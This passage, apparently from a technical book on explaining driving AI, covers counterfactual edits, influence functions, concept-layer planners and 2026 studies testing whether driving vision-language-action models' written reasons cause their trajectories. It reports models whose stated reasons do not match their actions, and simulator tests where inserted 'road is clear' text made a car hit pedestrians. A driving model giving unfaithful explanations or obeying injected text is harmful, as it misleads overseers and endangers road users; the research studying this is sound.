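Deleting the child from the scene is a simple counterfactual. When a planner takes an object list as its input, the engineer can make this change exactly by removing the child's entry, without editing an image to fill in the street behind the child. Testing every object in a scene of 20 this way takes 20 runs of the planner, each with one object missing.

Removing one object at a time fails when there is more than one sufficient reason to brake. If a child is in the road and the traffic light is red, the car still brakes when either one is removed, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing objects two at a time would reveal both, but would take 190 runs for 20 objects. The engineer can also place one object at a time in an otherwise empty street. Removing an object tests whether it was necessary for the choice, and placing it alone tests whether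 it was sufficient.

With a planner that works from camera images, a program can search for a change that reverses the decision. Given an image $x$ and a different decision $y'$, such as driving on, it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \Big[\ell\big(f(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')\Big]$$

The first term is small when the planner $f$ makes the new decision, the second is small when the new image stays close to the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the program can alter any pixel, it tends to find a faint pattern of noise that flips the decision but that no camera would record. Developers therefore search among images that a generative model can produce, so that the result still looks like a street. Some generative models describe each object separately, which lets the engineer allow the program to repaint or move one object while the rest of the scene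 stays fixed.

The explanation depends on what the program is allowed to change. If it may alter only the van, any explanation it finds will involve the van, even if a smaller change to the child would also have reversed the decision. A search also returns only one of the many changes that might work. If the planner drives on once the program has removed a reflection from the van's window, this is good evidence of a shortcut, because a safe planner should not need the reflection to brake. Seeing it drive on after the child is removed shows the engineer that it responds to her in this scene, but not whether it would on a darker street.

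A driving decision includes what to do, how much and when. A program that searches only for a switch between "stop" and "go" will miss a change that delays braking by 0.2 seconds, which is long enough for the car to hit the child in the running example. It is better to record the whole trajectory for each edited scene and compare speeds and positions moment by moment.

### Tracing a choice to training examples

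Changing a scene shows what a planner responds to, but a developer who wants to repair the planner also needs to know which training recordings led to that response. The direct method is to remove a recording, retrain the planner and see what changes, but repeating this for a million recordings would take far too much computation. An influence function estimates the result without retraining.

Training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average error over $N$ examples. Removing one example $z$ shifts that minimum slightly. How far it shifts depends on how strongly $z$ was pulling on the parameters, which is its gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$, and on how steeply the average error rises around the minimum, which is described by a matrix of second derivatives $H$, the Hessian. The estimated change in the parameters is

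$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

and the estimated change in the error on a particular scene $z_{\text{test}}$ is

$$\Delta \ell(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the error in that scene would rise without the example $z$, so $z$ helped, while a negative value means that $z$ increased the error.

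A model with one parameter is simple enough to check the formula by hand. Suppose the model always brakes at $\theta$ metres per second squared, and five drivers in its training data braked at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. If the error for each driver is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is that driver's braking, the best value of $\theta$ is the average, 3, and $H$ is 1. The hard-braking example has a gradient of $3 - 7 = -4$, so the formula gives a change in $\theta$ of $-4/5$ if that example is removed, to 2.2. The true average of the other four is 2. This estimate is close, and it would be closer with more examples, because each one would have less effect on $\theta$.

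The formula is much harder to apply to a neural network, whose Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a program can only approximate the inverse. In many directions the average error is almost flat, and dividing by a curvature close to zero produces huge values. Programmers therefore add a small constant, the damping, to the curvature before they divide. Where the curvature is 0.001, raising the damping from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the factor that multiplies the gradient from 500 to 91. Damping affects some directions more than others, so the choice of constant can change the ranking of the training examples, even though the constant doesn't describe anything about driving. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that retraining would return to nearly the same one, but networks trained from different random starting points can end up with different parameters.

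If one encounter with a child fills 50 nearly identical frames, removing any single frame changes almost nothing, so each frame's estimated influence is tiny even if the planner learned most of its behaviour around children from that encounter. Developers should therefore estimate the influence of whole drives or encounters. They can then retrain the planner without the few with the highest estimates and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

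### A layer of concepts inside a planner

Sorting the recordings into named types of scene and making the planner decide by those types gives a coarser but more stable link to the training data. Networks that pass all their information through a small set of named quantities are called concept bottleneck models. de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, considered using these models to strengthen safety arguments for classifiers.

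Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional have built such a layer, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), into a planner and driven a real car with it. CW-Net first appeared in a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the study on 2 September 2026.

The original planner's input $s$ is a description of the scene, with the road users that perception has detected, the map and the route, but no camera images. A scene encoder $H$ (a network, unrelated to the Hessian) condenses this into a set of numbers $h$, and a generator $G$ proposes $k$ candidate trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$. A second encoder $E$ combines $h$ with each candidate $\tau_i$ into $z_i$. A reward layer $R$ then uses $z_i$ to rate how closely the candidate resembles what a human driver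 would do, and the car follows the highest-rated candidate. The planner learned these ratings from 80 hours of expert human driving.

CW-Net keeps everything up to $z_i$ and replaces the last step. A concept classifier $C$ converts $z_i$ into scores for types of scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer $R'$ rates the candidate from those scores:

$$r'_i = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big)$$

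The encoders and the generator are frozen, so training jointly updates only $C$ and $R'$. $C$ is trained to match scene-type labels, and $R'$ is trained to choose the trajectory that the original planner would have chosen. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million labelled examples in the training data for the concepts.

$R'$ takes only the concept scores as input, so anything that affects the choice between candidates has to act through those scores. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful for this reason. A concept layer running alongside the planner could at best correlate with its choices.

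Making explanations faithful usually reduces a planner's performance, but here the reduction seems to have been small. In simulated driving on the nuPlan benchmark, the planner's results with and without CW-Net differed by less than 1% on every measure. These results are averages, so the two versions may still choose differently in a few rare scenes. The guarantee covers only the version that contains CW-Net. If a manufacturer drove with the original planner and used CW-Net to explain its choices afterwards, the guarantee would not hold in those scenes.

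### Three cases on a closed course

The researchers drove the car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, and a screen showed the concept scores as percentages. Motional's planner was a good subject because it made mistakes. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes it as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps".

In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high, and parked cars were nearby. When the driver manually drove the car away from them, the score fell and the car set off again. This supports the explanation that the parked cars caused the stops, although moving the car also changed its view of everything else. Moving the parked cars would have been a cleaner test.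 The case used a variant of the CW-Net architecture.

Elsewhere, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop, even with no vehicle there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. They aligned the two runs' speed curves and concept-score curves in time and calculated the distance between each pair. The distances were 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events, so the runs were nearly identical.

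Removing the cone proved that it was not needed for the stop, but left open whether the phantom vehicle was, because other concept scores may have changed at the same moment. An engineer could settle this by replaying the scene with the "approaching stopped vehicle" score held at its usual level, without altering the others. If the planner then drove on, that score would be the cause of the stop.

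The third case matters most for safety. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver reasonably assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the "close to cyclist" score stayed below 1%. After noticing this, the driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis found that a separate rule-based system had stopped the car. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit them.

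The car's screen also displayed a list of the objects that perception had found, including the cyclist. The planner did not use this list, so a driver who relied on it would have been falsely reassured. Every run would have passed a test that recorded only whether the car stopped.

MIT News credits the explanations with revealing that the planner wasn't configured for cyclists, a stronger claim than the one in the preprint. A score near zero gave the driver a reason for doubt, but it could also have come from a faulty classifier. Kenny and colleagues mention that the concept could also be missing because the training data had too few cyclists or the training error was poorly chosen. Engineers had to examine the planner's inputs to find the real cause.

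### Faithful to the planner, wrong about the road

The phantom vehicle illustrates how an explanation can be faithful to the planner's calculation and still be false. "Approaching stopped vehicle" described the calculation well, but the road was empty. An engineer looking for faults wants this kind of explanation, because a classifier that corrected the mistake would have hidden it. But a passenger or driver who takes it as a description of the road will be misled.

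Such errors were common in the preprint. On recordings kept out of training, the concept classifier had a mean accuracy of 54%. It found 77% of the scenes that had a given label (recall), but only 23% of its positive answers were correct (precision). The published version still has errors in its supplementary results, according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

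The planner drove about as well as before despite these errors. If it decides by concepts, and most positive answers are wrong, its driving should have got worse. A likely explanation is that the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

The formula for $r'_i$ implies that the scores must carry information beyond the concept labels. CW-Net computes a separate set of scores for each candidate trajectory, whereas the labels describe the scene, which is the same for all of them. If the scores matched the labels exactly, they would be identical for every candidate, $R'$ would rate all the candidates equally and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The planner must therefore rely on differences between scores that the labels do not account for. Some of these differences fit the concept's name, since swinging towards a parked car does bring another vehicle closer.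 Others could encode anything that helps $R'$ to copy the original planner, such as how sharply the path bends or whether there is a child for whom no concept exists. Researchers call this concept leakage.

The screen can conceal it. $R'$ works with the raw score $c$, which can be any number, while the driver sees a percentage. With the common conversion

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c}}$$

a raw score of 5 appears as 99.3% and a raw score of 7 as 99.9%. The driver sees hardly any change, but the difference of 2 may decide which trajectory $R'$ prefers.

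An engineer can measure leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before it reaches $R'$ and checking how much worse the car drives. If the car can no longer choose sensible paths, most of the information guiding it was in the part of the scores that people don't see. Adding concepts would help, particularly ones that describe the candidate path as well as the scene, though every new concept needs labels.

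Even a concept without leakage explains only the last step of the planner's decision. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can attribute a stop to a scene's resemblance to "approaching stopped vehicle" recordings but cannot explain why the planner treated them as similar. An earlier method from the same line of work compared each scene with particular recorded examples, and Kenny and colleagues suggest combining it with CW-Net. In the phantom case, the combination might have helped an engineer find the recording that resembled an empty stretch of road.

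### Training concepts to cause the output

A concept layer may also show a high score that has no effect on the choice, because $R'$ can give any concept little or no weight. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "passenger pickup" concept that activates in a driving policy without affecting what the car does. The paper's successor to CW-Net, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), includes each concept's effect in its training.

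The method comes from mediation analysis, which economists and epidemiologists use to work out how a cause produces its effect. If a training course raises wages, for example, they may ask how much of the rise comes through better skills and how much through new contacts. Skills and contacts are the mediators. The total effect $TE$ divides into

$$TE = DE + \sum_j IE_j + IE_\mu$$

where $DE$ is the direct effect that bypasses the mediators, $IE_j$ is the indirect effect through mediator $j$ and $IE_\mu$ is what the mediators' interactions contribute. In CCW-Net the concepts are the mediators. As in CW-Net, there is no path around them, so $DE$ is zero.

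CCW-Net represents each concept as a vector, a short list of numbers, where CW-Net used a single score. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how it is present, such as how sharp a left turn is. A final network $h_\phi$ computes the output from all the vectors $M$. Training then compares the output before and after certain edits to them. Two of these comparisons start with every vector set to zero. One switches on all the concepts together and the other switches on concept $j$ alone:

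$$\Delta^0 = h_\phi(M) - h_\phi(0), \qquad \Delta^0_j = h_\phi(\text{only } M_j) - h_\phi(0)$$

Suppose an expert would brake at 5 metres per second squared, the network outputs 0 when all vectors are zero, and the concepts "pedestrian at the kerb" and "narrow street" are present. Alone, the concepts produce braking of 3.5 and 0.5, but together they produce 5. Their separate effects add up to 4, which is 1 less than the expert's braking, so the concepts fail the test of sufficiency. The sum is also 1 less than their joint effect, so they fail the test of independence. Training penalises the network for each failure by the square of the shortfall, so both penalties are 1.

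A third penalty, for necessity, applies when a concept such as "close to cyclist" is absent. Training replaces the concept's vector with one that represents its presence and penalises any change in the output. The replacement comes from a separate model that learns what each concept's vectors look like when the concept is present and when it is absent.

If someone adds a cyclist to a driving scene, the car should respond, but this penalty trains the output not to respond when the cyclist's concept is switched on. The final network receives only the vectors, so it can distinguish an inserted cyclist from a real one only by details of the cyclist's vector or by the other concepts. The penalty could make the planner less likely to brake for phantom vehicles if done well, but it could also make the planner slow to react to a real cyclist in an unusual setting if done badly.

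An optional fourth penalty requires each concept that is present to contribute at least an equal share of the total effect. With two concepts, each must account for at least half of the braking. This prevents one concept from producing the whole effect while another is displayed but contributes nothing. In the example, however, it would push the network to give a narrow street as much weight as a pedestrian.

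Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on aircraft flying in formation, a simple driving simulator called CarRacing, and photographs of 200 bird species. They conclude that its explanations are "quantifiably causal". They measured the effects with an estimator separate from the model that supplied the replacement vectors during training.

The driving test is nevertheless much simpler than driving on a street, where a cyclist, a stopped van and a child can all be present at once. In CarRacing, a network steers a car around an empty track, and the three concepts are "left", "right" and "straight". These nearly restate the steering command, so they do little to explain it. Exactly one of them applies at any time, which also makes the independence test easy, because absent concepts have vectors close to zero and there is only one effect to add up. The awkward case of the inserted cyclist does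 not arise either, since a track cannot be straight and bend left in the same place.

Two limits of CW-Net remain in the new design. First, Rountree and colleagues say that they measure the effect of the concepts on the output and make no claims about the effect of the input. A concept can therefore cause braking, exactly as displayed, in response to a vehicle that isn't there. Second, the penalties don't restrict what the direction of a present concept's vector encodes, and a vector has more room than a single score for information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

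The method also assumes that the chosen concepts capture the main factors behind the output. If no concept covers a child hidden by a van, any effect she has on the network's output must pass through the other concepts, and the analysis will attribute it to one of them.

### What drivers do with the explanations

On the test course, the concept display changed how the driver used the car, and in the cyclist case the driver had a good reason for the change. But the test involved only one driver, who was experienced and accompanied by an engineer and a researcher. Kenny and colleagues then ran an online study in which 120 people saw simulations of the events in the three cases. In the control condition, which made up half of the design, people received a generic explanation. All participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example that the cone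 had made the car stop.

Agreement averaged 3.37 among people who had seen CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 in the control group. This difference is very large, at 1.58 times the typical spread of the ratings. However, in all three cases the study used, the driver was wrong and the display pointed towards a better answer. A false but convincing explanation might have lowered agreement just as much. The result shows that people take in the explanations and revise their beliefs, but not that they can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

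The published paper tests prediction more directly. The Rundown reports an online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and a second study, on situational awareness, with 99 participants. The second study compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a fairer baseline than a generic sentence because speed and steering also help people predict what a car will do next. The concept explanations improved predictions, including in surprising events.

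The 99-person study used recordings made on public roads while a person drove the car. This made it safe to record ordinary traffic, but it also meant that the planner's mistakes never moved the car in those scenes. Participants watching at home also didn't have to steer, check mirrors or decide whether to take over.

The display is likely to take drivers' attention off the road. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that displays in production cars must avoid distracting people. At 30 km/h a car covers 8.3 metres in one second, so a driver who glances at the screen for a second as the child appears 7.5 metres ahead will reach her before looking up. A display can help only before the child appears, by giving the driver a reason to approach the parked van more slowly.

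Frequent false concepts would make even that difficult. If three out of four warnings of a stopped vehicle were wrong, as the preprint's average precision suggests, a driver who slowed for each one would usually do so for no reason, and would probably soon stop looking at them. A correct concept could also do harm. A driver who sees "close to cyclist" at 95% may relax, although the score doesn't indicate whether the planner will brake early enough.

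Test engineers don't face this time pressure. They can record the concept scores on every drive, search them later for mismatches, such as a stop for a cyclist when the cyclist score was near zero, and replay those scenes with one object or score changed. The Rundown notes that nobody has yet established whether CW-Net reduces crashes. To find out whether the display makes driving safer, researchers would have to give ordinary drivers correct explanations, wrong ones or none, in a simulator or on a test track, and measure where they look and how soon they take over.

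## Do the reasons that driving models write account for how they drive?

CW-Net's planner must use the concept scores that the driver sees on the screen to make its choice. A vision-language-action model (VLA) writes a more readable reason, such as "slow down for the child beside the van", but its design does not force the trajectory to depend on that sentence. In 2026 several research teams tested whether the trajectory does depend on it, mostly by changing the sentence or the images and measuring how far the trajectory moved. Their results seem to contradict each other, even for the same model, partly because the teams changed and measured different things.

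### From captions to reasons written first

BDD-X, a 2018 dataset, pairs driving videos with written reasons for what the car does. A network trained on such pairs learns to write plausible reasons, even for a manoeuvre that a person or another network chose.

VLAs write first and plan second. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the two steps as

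$$c \sim p_\theta(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(a \mid c, x)$$

where $x$ is everything the model receives (camera images, the car's recent motion and background text), $c$ is the written reasoning and $a$ is the trajectory.

The models differ in how their text feeds into the step that produces a trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reasoning, then tokens that represent small movements of the car, so it predicts every movement from a context that includes the words. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and a second network then refines random noise into a trajectory using the internal numbers that the language model has stored for the images and the sentence. ORION answers three rounds of questions, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It compresses the result into one planning token, which its planner uses without receiving the words.

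In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. They warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. They also point out that language is an awkward medium for planning a path, because a rubbish bin and a stalled car are described very differently but a driver steers around both in the same way.

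In 2025 Song and colleagues proposed that the written reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of planning. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background text. Planning could stay strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the background text, much as planners on nuScenes do well from the car's own speed. These results suggest that learning to write reasons adds little to planning. They do not show whether a trained model uses the reasons it writes, because the experiment compared different models. Testing that requires changing the written reasoning within one model while keeping everything else the same.

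### Editing the reason

Manalu and colleagues did this with four released models. Each model wrote its reasoning for a recorded scene, and the researchers altered the text and had the same model plan again from the altered version, with the same images and random numbers. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
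- **Swap:** insert the decision sentence from another scene.
- **Mistake:** have a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" around a truck becomes "nudge right".
- **Negate:** reverse the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear.

A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. The researchers therefore also had each model plan from a paraphrase of its own text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For an edit $T$ in scene $s$,

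$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory from the unedited text and $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If "the road is clear" moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a rewording of "slow down for the child" moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 metres.

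To judge whether such a distance is large, they also blanked the model's cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. These are the effects of the edits as a percentage of the camera effect:

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
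| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

DriveLM supplied 799 scenes from nuScenes, and Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset supplied 349 events. Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. The negative figure for ORION means that rewriting its decision moved its trajectory slightly less than a paraphrase did. This may be partly because the researchers edited the justification that follows ORION's recommended action, which could have left the recommendation unchanged.

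Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Each of the three changes of meaning moves its trajectory by 14 to 19% of the camera effect, while deleting the sentence moves it hardly more than paraphrasing does. A false sentence can evidently change the trajectory, but the model's own sentence makes little difference on average. This may be because the sentence usually repeats what the model has already taken from the images.

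Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak, but blanking every camera is a drastic change to compare against, and a fifth of its effect can matter on the road. The "mistake" edit moved the last point of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane.

The subtraction can also understate the effect of meaning, because it compares how far the trajectory moves in each case and ignores the direction. Suppose a paraphrase moves the trajectory 0.3 metres to the left and the opposite instruction moves it 0.5 metres to the right. The formula gives 0.2 metres, although the two resulting trajectories are 0.8 metres apart. In general, the distance between the paraphrase's trajectory and the edited text's is at least $\Delta_T$ and may be much more. Also, if changing "left" to "right" moves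 the trajectory 0.6 metres, the formula counts that movement the same whether the trajectory shifts right, as the new text requires, or only gets shorter.

The researchers then changed the images instead of the text. They used a program to erase the object that the model had given as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text never cited the erased object, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras see. But the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how many such cases they found, so the example shows only that they occur.

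### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues ran a simpler test that required no editing. They took the scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

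The endpoint is a poor measure of small movements, because the side is judged against the direction in which the car is pointing at the start. At 36 km/h a car covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory. On a bend of radius $R$, following the lane for a distance $L$ moves the car sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{L^2}{2R} = \frac{64^2}{2 \times 500} \approx 4.1 \text{ m}$$

for a gentle curve with a radius of 500 metres. A nudge around an obstacle is often only a metre or so, and the car may be back in the middle of the lane before the trajectory ends.

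In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) found a case where the trajectory matched what the model wrote but seemed to contradict it. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a bin was sticking out into the lane. Within the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Its trajectory still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading because the lane itself bent to the right.

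However, bends in the road are unlikely to explain the whole result. Suppose the model always makes the nudge it describes, but in a share $b$ of the scenes the road determines whether the endpoint is to the left or right, with each equally likely. The expected rate of matches is then $1 - b/2$. The observed rate for Alpamayo-1.5 is 46%, and with 155 cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 54%. Even at 54%, $b$ would be about 0.93, meaning that the road, or a return to the middle of the lane, hid the nudge in more than nine scenes out of ten. Repeating the count with distances measured from the lane centre, or only on straight roads, would show how much of the mismatch is real.

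AutoVLA's good score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Its left and right trajectories typically end about seven metres apart, which suggests turns more than small sideways shifts, and the model receives a driving instruction as input. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" in the text and the turn in the trajectory. That would explain why the text and trajectory nearly always match even though changing the text's meaning has little effect on the trajectory.

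### Inserting reasons in a simulator

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. The Uber team ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator and replaced the models' reasoning with its own text. On an empty city street with a green light, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to travel an average of 0.35 metres less over the next two seconds when the text was about a pedestrian, 0.39 metres less when it was about a stopped car, and 0.08 metres more when it told the car to accelerate.

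The effect was much larger when the simulated car drove according to these plans. After 5.9 seconds with the false text about a car in the way, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On a suburban street, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four of its trials, while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

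Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and kept inserting text saying the road was clear. Without that text, the car had always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The researchers conclude that text can override what the cameras show when the obstacle is visually slight, but not when it is prominent. If so, text could also override the sight of a child half hidden behind a van.

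When the reasons a model writes strongly affect its driving, they are more useful to an investigator, but a false reason can also cause a crash. Text that has no effect on the driving avoids this danger, but it can't explain why the car drove as it did.

ORION's trajectories also responded to text, but not to its meaning. The researchers took a passage the model had written while braking and inserted it throughout another run, which shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had nearly the same effect (81.4% of steps, 0.43 metres). Repeating the single word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's descriptions on that route, shortened the planned distance by 0.85 metres.

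Yet judged only by how well its text matched its driving, ORION would have seemed the most faithful of the three. Its stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down was compatible with its planned speed in at least 74% of cases in every kind of scene and at every range of distances. For Alpamayo-1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. Part of the mismatch arose because the Alpamayo models braked early and were already crawling while their text still called for slowing down. ORION's text and trajectory seem to agree because both respond to the same images.

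### Why the two teams disagree about Alpamayo

The two intervention studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In both, Alpamayo-1.5's driving responds to the meaning of its written reasons more consistently than Alpamayo-R1's does, and ORION's barely responds. The studies disagree mainly about how strongly Alpamayo-1.5's reasons and driving are linked, and several differences between their tests are relevant to that disagreement.

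Manalu and colleagues used real recordings from Nvidia's own dataset, the kind of data the Alpamayo models are designed for. CARLA's computer graphics are unfamiliar to these models, which probably makes them rely less on their cameras and more on their text. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their effect sizes as upper bounds. They expect the effects to go in the same direction on real images, but have not tested this because licensing restrictions kept them from using familiar data.

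The two teams also used different controls. As a check, Nguyen and colleagues reinserted a model's own words, which changed nothing. This rules out damage from the insertion itself but not a reaction to unfamiliar wording, which a paraphrase would have measured. For Alpamayo-1.5, however, text about obstacles shortened the plans and text about accelerating lengthened them, and a mere reaction to new wording would be unlikely to match the meaning this way. Manalu and colleagues controlled better for wording, but their measure leaves out the direction of the change.

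The effects on a single plan may differ by only a factor of about two. If the text makes the car brake steadily, the lost distance grows with the square of time, so 0.39 metres after two seconds becomes about 4 metres after 6.4 seconds. Manalu and colleagues measured 2.1 metres at the end of the trajectory, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The comparison is rough because many of their edits concerned steering.

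The 20-metre figure comes from closed-loop driving, in which the simulator carries out each plan and the model then plans again from the new position. The false text about a stopped car reduced the distance travelled by 0.39 metres in the first two seconds of a single plan, but by 2.1 metres in two seconds of closed-loop driving, probably because each new plan started from a lower speed and the text prompted more braking. Tests on recordings can fairly measure how much one sentence affects one plan, but they understate the effect of a persistent false sentence on driving because they cannot measure this accumulation.

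Neither team is sure why Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning more than its predecessor. Both point to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good outputs. Manalu and colleagues state that this is the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues report that the newer model also has a stronger language model and more training data. Yu and colleagues complicate the explanation further by describing Alpamayo-R1 as having had reinforcement learning too. Perhaps the published method included that stage and the released version did not. A developer who wants more faithful text should not assume that reinforcement learning alone will produce it.

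### When text and trajectory change together

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of Nvidia degraded the camera images but did not edit the text. They tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes with eight kinds of artificial noise, fog, darkness and glare. The model's trajectory moved by an average of 4.1 metres when it wrote exactly the same sentence as it had for the clean images, and by 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as much, when any word changed.

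The ratio is striking, but the distances are easy to misread because they combine the movement of all 64 trajectory points into one number, the square root of the sum of the squares. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a typical movement per point of about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. The paper treats a total above 5 metres as unsafe and describes it as enough to leave several lanes at motorway speed. Spread evenly, however, 5 metres is a shift of about 0.6 metres per point, which would often leave the car in its lane.

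The result is compatible with a weak link between text and driving, because it does not measure that link. Fog that hides the vehicle ahead can change the sentence from "keep distance to the lead vehicle" to "keep lane", and can independently change the trajectory. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the relationship is correlational and that text and trajectory may have a common source inside the model. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the foggy images and inserting the sentence written for the clean ones. If the trajectory returned to the one produced from the clean images, the error would have come through the text, whereas an unchanged trajectory would mean that the fog had acted on it directly.

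They also ran the model without its reasoning by limiting it to a single token of text. Its average error from the human driver's path was 2.06 metres with reasoning and 2.33 metres without. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence that writing affects driving. But it removes the text without testing whether its meaning matters, and the model may plan worse simply because it wasn't trained with its text cut off this way.

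Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, looked for a different kind of correlation, between models. They wrote 7,285 questions about 850 nuScenes scenes to test whether a model can identify what affects the car. In one example, the car proceeds because the light is green, a pedestrian beside the crossing has no effect yet but would if they stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. Some questions are only about what occurs together, the only kind of relationship that BDD-X covers by their comparison. Others cover what would happen if the light turned red, or what would have happened if it had been red.

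The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Most of the questions have two possible answers and the rest have four, so guessing would score about 46%. Ten of the models were built for driving. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general-purpose models that share their language backbones, and the driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower. Training a model to drive had evidently reduced its ability to reason about the scene in words.

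The models also had to produce trajectories for altered scenes. Nobody had driven in these scenes, so a program that used a language model worked out the reference trajectories. Models that answered the questions well did no better on this task, and most models either overreacted to the change or kept to the trajectory for the original scene. With at most 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have been missed.

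Answering a set question is also a different task from writing a reason while driving, so how well a model answers does not show whether its written reasons affect its driving. The benchmark is best understood as evidence against the common inference that a model that answers sensibly about a child at the kerb will also plan sensibly around her.

### Training models to mean what they write

If the link between a model's stated reasons and its driving is weak, developers can try to strengthen it in training. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the driving. The lower error that Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured with reasoning switched on is evidence that the reasoning is functional, but it doesn't establish whether the reasoning is faithful.

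Foutter and colleagues first compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, with a person judging the written reasons. The trajectories often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding good driving had not reliably produced better reasons.

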